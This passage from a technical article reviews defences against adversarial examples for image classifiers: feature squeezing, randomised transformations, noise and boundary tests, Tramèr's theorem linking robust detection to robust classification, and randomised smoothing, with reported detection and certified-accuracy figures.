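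The result doesn't extend to colour images either. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues attacked feature squeezing directly with a limit of 0.1. The detector caught 0.8% of PGD examples and 2.1% of Carlini-Wagner examples while flagging 10% of clean images.

### Random filters and random angles

A defender can choose the transformation at random for each image, so that the attacker can't know in advance which one the detector will use. Xu and colleagues tried this with the filter that reduces digits to black and white. They drew the threshold between black and white from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of fixing it at 0.5. About 95% of the thresholds then lie between 0.375 and 0.625. Clean digits have few pixels in that range, so randomizing the threshold probably causes few extra false alarms, but they don't report a new false positive rate.

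The random filter reduced the success rate of attacks aiming for any wrong label from 68% to 17.0%, but an attack adapted to the randomness raised it to 46.5%. When aiming for the least likely class, the adapted attack succeeded on 28.5% of digits, more often than the original attack had against the fixed filter. It needed even larger perturbations, with an average $L_2$ size of 3.63 to 5.76 instead of 2.80 to 4.67, and Xu and colleagues again set no limit on them.

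Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern with rotation. Their detector, which used 45 shifted and rotated copies of each image, caught nearly 99% of attacks made without knowledge of it but almost none from an attacker who knew it. That attacker did have to make larger changes to the images. The average $L_2$ size of the changes rose from 1.94 to 2.55 with no confidence margin, and from 3.29 to 7.64 with a margin of 20.

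They then replaced each fixed angle with a random angle within 5 degrees of it. On MNIST, the detector now caught 85% of informed attacks with no margin. They put the rate at around 70% across all margins and both datasets. Each informed attack took about 75 seconds to make on a laptop, versus 4 seconds for an uninformed one. The random angles slightly reduced detection of uninformed attacks, to 96% in the MNIST comparison.

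The 85% detection rate depends on the attacker not knowing which angles the detector will draw. When Tian and colleagues gave the attacker the exact angles, detection fell to zero. They didn't test an attack adapted to the whole range of angles, but Xu and colleagues' experience with the random filter suggests that such an attack would push detection below 85%. Tian and colleagues plot the randomised detectors' accuracy on clean images, but don't state the corresponding false positive rate.

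Random transformations make false alarms on clean images harder to investigate, even if the average false positive rate stays the same. A photograph with a score near the threshold may raise an alarm on one attempt and pass on the next, so an operator may be unable to reproduce the alarm.

### Random noise and distance to the boundary

Yu and colleagues proposed a detector specifically for informed attackers. It combines two tests that they expected to work against each other.

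The noise test is a transformation detector that adds random noise to a copy of the image and measures the L1 distance between the predictions for the original and the copy. Clean photographs usually keep their labels under noise, while an adversarial example close to a decision boundary often doesn't. The boundary test runs an attack on the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change its label. Clean photographs need few steps, because a deliberate perturbation can easily move them over a boundary even though random noise rarely does. An adversarial image placed far inside the wrong class's region to withstand noise needs more steps. The detector flags an image if either the distance or the step count is too high.

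The table gives each detector's lowest detection rate across the informed attacks that Yu and colleagues tried on ImageNet, with a limit of 0.1.

| Detector | Detection rate at 20% false positives | Detection rate at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise test alone | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| Boundary test alone, steps to a chosen label | 20.5% | 12.0% |
| Combined detector | 49.0% | 26.4% |

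Later re-evaluations overturned this claim and similar ones, as Tramèr reports of many of the detectors in his survey.

Even if its published results had held up, the detector would have been hard to use. The combined detector flagged one clean photograph in five and still missed half of the attacks. It also took about five seconds to check a clean image, mostly because of the boundary test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also advise against using the detector where its assumptions fail. Those assumptions failed on CIFAR-10, where the classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet classifier.

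### How a robust detector yields a robust classifier

Tramèr proves that any detector that withstands every attack up to a distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack up to $\varepsilon/2$, though the classifier may be far too slow to run. The difference in difficulty between detecting an adversarial example and labelling it correctly is therefore smaller than many researchers have assumed. They expected detection to be easier because an alarm requires less information than a label.

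In his proof, the classifier and the detector form one system, which answers each image with either a label or an alarm. The system is robust for a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it meets two conditions:

- It gives $x$ the correct label and raises no alarm.
- For every altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, it either raises an alarm or gives the correct label.

The new classifier always has to give a label. It handles an incoming image $z$ as follows:

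1. Run the system on $z$. If there is no alarm, return the label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that raises no alarm, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the system is robust for $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $z$. If the system raises no alarm on $z$, it labels $z$ correctly, because $z$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

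If $z$ does raise an alarm, the search may find an image $x'$ that doesn't. The distance from $x$ to $x'$ can't exceed the distance from $x$ to $z$ plus the distance from $z$ to $x'$:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, z) + d(z, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The system is robust up to $\varepsilon$, so an image at that distance that raises no alarm must have the correct label. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 8 brightness levels, the attacker can move 4 levels from the original and the search can move another 4, for a total of 8, which the detector still covers.

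The search always finds an image, because the clean image $x$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and raises no alarm. If the detector flagged the clean image, the search might find nothing and return a random label, or find only an image with a wrong label. The proof therefore counts a false alarm on a clean image as a failure, just like a missed attack.

Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid word into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid word.

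To apply the theorem to published detectors, Tramèr adds up the ways in which a system can fail:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{share of attacks missed} - \text{classifier's error rate}$$

One CIFAR-10 detector in Tramèr's survey had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks with an $L_2$ size of up to 4, and used a classifier with an error rate of 5%. Subtracting all three from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%. By the theorem, a classifier would then exist with a robust accuracy of 56% at a distance of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance. The detector had been tested against informed attacks, but he concludes that stronger ones could probably defeat it.

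Lowering the threshold improves this sum only while the miss rate falls by more percentage points than the false positive rate rises. A detector that flags every image misses no attacks, but its 100% false positive rate lowers the bound to zero or below, which makes the theorem useless for that detector.

### What the theorem rules out

Tramèr applied his formula to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was more robust than any built by 2021. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as applying to all attacks.

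One of the 12 is feature squeezing on ImageNet. Tramèr credits it with a robust accuracy of at least 67% for perturbations with an $L_2$ size of up to 1.0, compared with 54% for the best classifier at half that distance. The 67% is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' figures. Their classifier was 69.70% accurate, and their joint detector flagged 8.33% of clean images and missed 14.06% of all attacks. With these figures, the same formula gives 47%, below the 54%. This discrepancy affects the survey's count more than any judgement of feature squeezing, because the detector failed completely in Yu and colleagues' informed test.

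Yu and colleagues' detector had an implied robust accuracy of only 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. The figure is low because the detector had a 20% false positive rate and missed 51% of attacks, and the classifier made errors of its own. This test gave little reason to doubt the claim, which still proved wrong. The formula can therefore help identify implausible claims, but a plausible result doesn't confirm that a claim is correct.

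The theorem shows that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier that needs no more training data but may need an enormous search for every image. It doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible. Nobody knows whether that much computation would make robust classification easier. Tramèr doubts it, because the best robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. If he is right, a simple filter that reliably detected attacks designed to evade it would be a major breakthrough in classification too.

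The factor of two is a real advantage for detectors, and it is consistent with results for systems with mathematical guarantees. One such classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 brightness levels, and a detector had a proven accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8.

The theorem also doesn't apply to attackers who don't know about the detector, since a detector can catch nearly all the examples from one attack without being robust to others. It doesn't cover some kinds of alteration either. For example, a patch stuck on a stop sign can change a small area by any amount, and the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the inequality in the proof.

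Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust up to $\varepsilon$. The detector flags an image if any other image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. It therefore flags every clean image on which the classifier is not robust, even those the classifier labels correctly. With the classifier in the previous example, only 39% of clean images would pass with the right label.

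### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, offers a proven limit instead of a measured detection rate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a perturbation must be before it can change the winning label. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the most common label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label at most $p_B$, then no perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

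$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For instance, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28.

With only two classes, the formula reduces to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The proof considers all classifiers that give the label A to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of copies. The classifier that loses the most copies of A has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement, and its share of A falls to

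$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above one half as long as the perturbation is smaller than $R$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $R$ is 0.64 if 90% of the copies get the same label and 1.16 if 99% do. The proof makes no assumption about the network or the attack, so knowing the defence doesn't help an attacker whose perturbation is smaller than $R$.

The software estimates $p_A$ from a limited number of copies and uses a cautious lower bound. If the bound isn't above one half, the software can't guarantee any radius and abstains. For a user with a clean photograph, an abstention is much like a false alarm. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports experiments with 10,000 copies per image and a risk level of 0.001. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same label, the lower bound would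 be 0.9993 and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ about 1.6.

Noise makes clean images harder to classify too. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that get the right label, with a guarantee that no change to the image within the given radius will alter that label.

| Noise, $\sigma$ | Accuracy on clean images | Radius in $L_2$ | Certified accuracy |
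|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of clean photographs correctly, so the guarantee lowers accuracy by roughly 9 percentage points at the lowest noise level and 32 at the highest. By comparison, the 2x2 median filter lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 points in Xu and colleagues' study.

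The radii are small compared with the limits in other tests. A perturbation with an $L_2$ size of 1.0 could change 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels each. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by Yu and colleagues' limit of 0.1 would give an $L_2$ size of about 39, which is too large for the guarantee from randomised smoothing to cover.

Tramèr's reverse construction can turn these guarantees into a detector that raises an alarm whenever the guaranteed radius is below 0.5. For the 49% of photographs in the first row, the detector would catch every attack of up to 1.0 that caused a wrong label, apart from the small statistical risk. But it would also raise false alarms on 18% of clean photographs that are labeled correctly, because 67% get the right label and only 49% get it with a sufficient radius. Clean photographs with wrong labels could cause more false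 alarms.

The classifier usually has to train on noisy images first. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 in $L_1$, the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Certified accuracy was 55.7% to 69.8% with training on noise but 10.2% to 12.8% without it, little better than guessing among ten classes.

*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) places a trained noise-removing network in front of an existing classifier, which doesn't need retraining. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, this raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%, with 60% accuracy on clean images. The paper notes that attackers soon broke earlier defences that transformed the image before classification, including feature squeezing. Denoised smoothing also transforms the image, but its guarantee comes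 from a vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the image and doesn't require the network to remove the attacker's perturbation.

Randomised smoothing takes far more computation than a transformation detector, which runs the classifier only twice. *RRISE* (2026) reports that smoothing can require up to 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet photograph, and more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor for 50,000 photographs, or nearly two minutes each. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* claims to make certification almost ten times as fast, but that would still be slow for a camera that takes 20 pictures a second.

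### Transformation detectors in recent evaluations

Recent papers use transformation detectors mainly as a baseline for newer methods. In 2026, Kaul and colleagues reported that a median filter detected 72% to 82% of PGD attacks. Yu and colleagues measured similar rates when the attacker didn't know about the detector, but only 0.3% when the attacker did.

In their paper on GraphRectify, a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another, Vashagh and Razavi-Far list smoothing and colour reduction among the established detection signals. They warn that attackers can often bypass detectors that seemed reliable when tested against attacks designed without knowledge of the detector, so their final evaluation used only attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector.

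*Learning to Verify* tests a more recent detector, which doesn't transform the image, against attackers who know how it works. The detector raises an alarm when a second network assigns too low a probability to the first network's label. The second network was trained on PGD attacks against both networks, with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The table gives detection rates for informed attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over three training runs.

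| Dataset | PGD, $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner type, $L_2$ limit of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 41.7% | 2.4% |
| STL-10 (larger colour pictures) | 46.9% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner attacks was below the false positive rate, so raising alarms at random at the false positive rate would have caught more of them. The $L_2$ limit also allowed larger perturbations. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an $L_2$ size of 1.74, and attackers in the last column could make perturbations up to 1.7 times that size. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop comes from the unfamiliar attack and how much from the larger perturbations.

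Vashagh and Razavi-Far also directly attacked four older kinds of detector that use the classifier's confidence or internal features, and report that their own did substantially better under the $L_\infty$ attacks. They included no transformation detector in that comparison, so the most direct evidence on how smoothing performs on colour photographs against an informed attacker is still Yu and colleagues' 2019 test. For rotation, the only such test is Tian and colleagues', which used small images.
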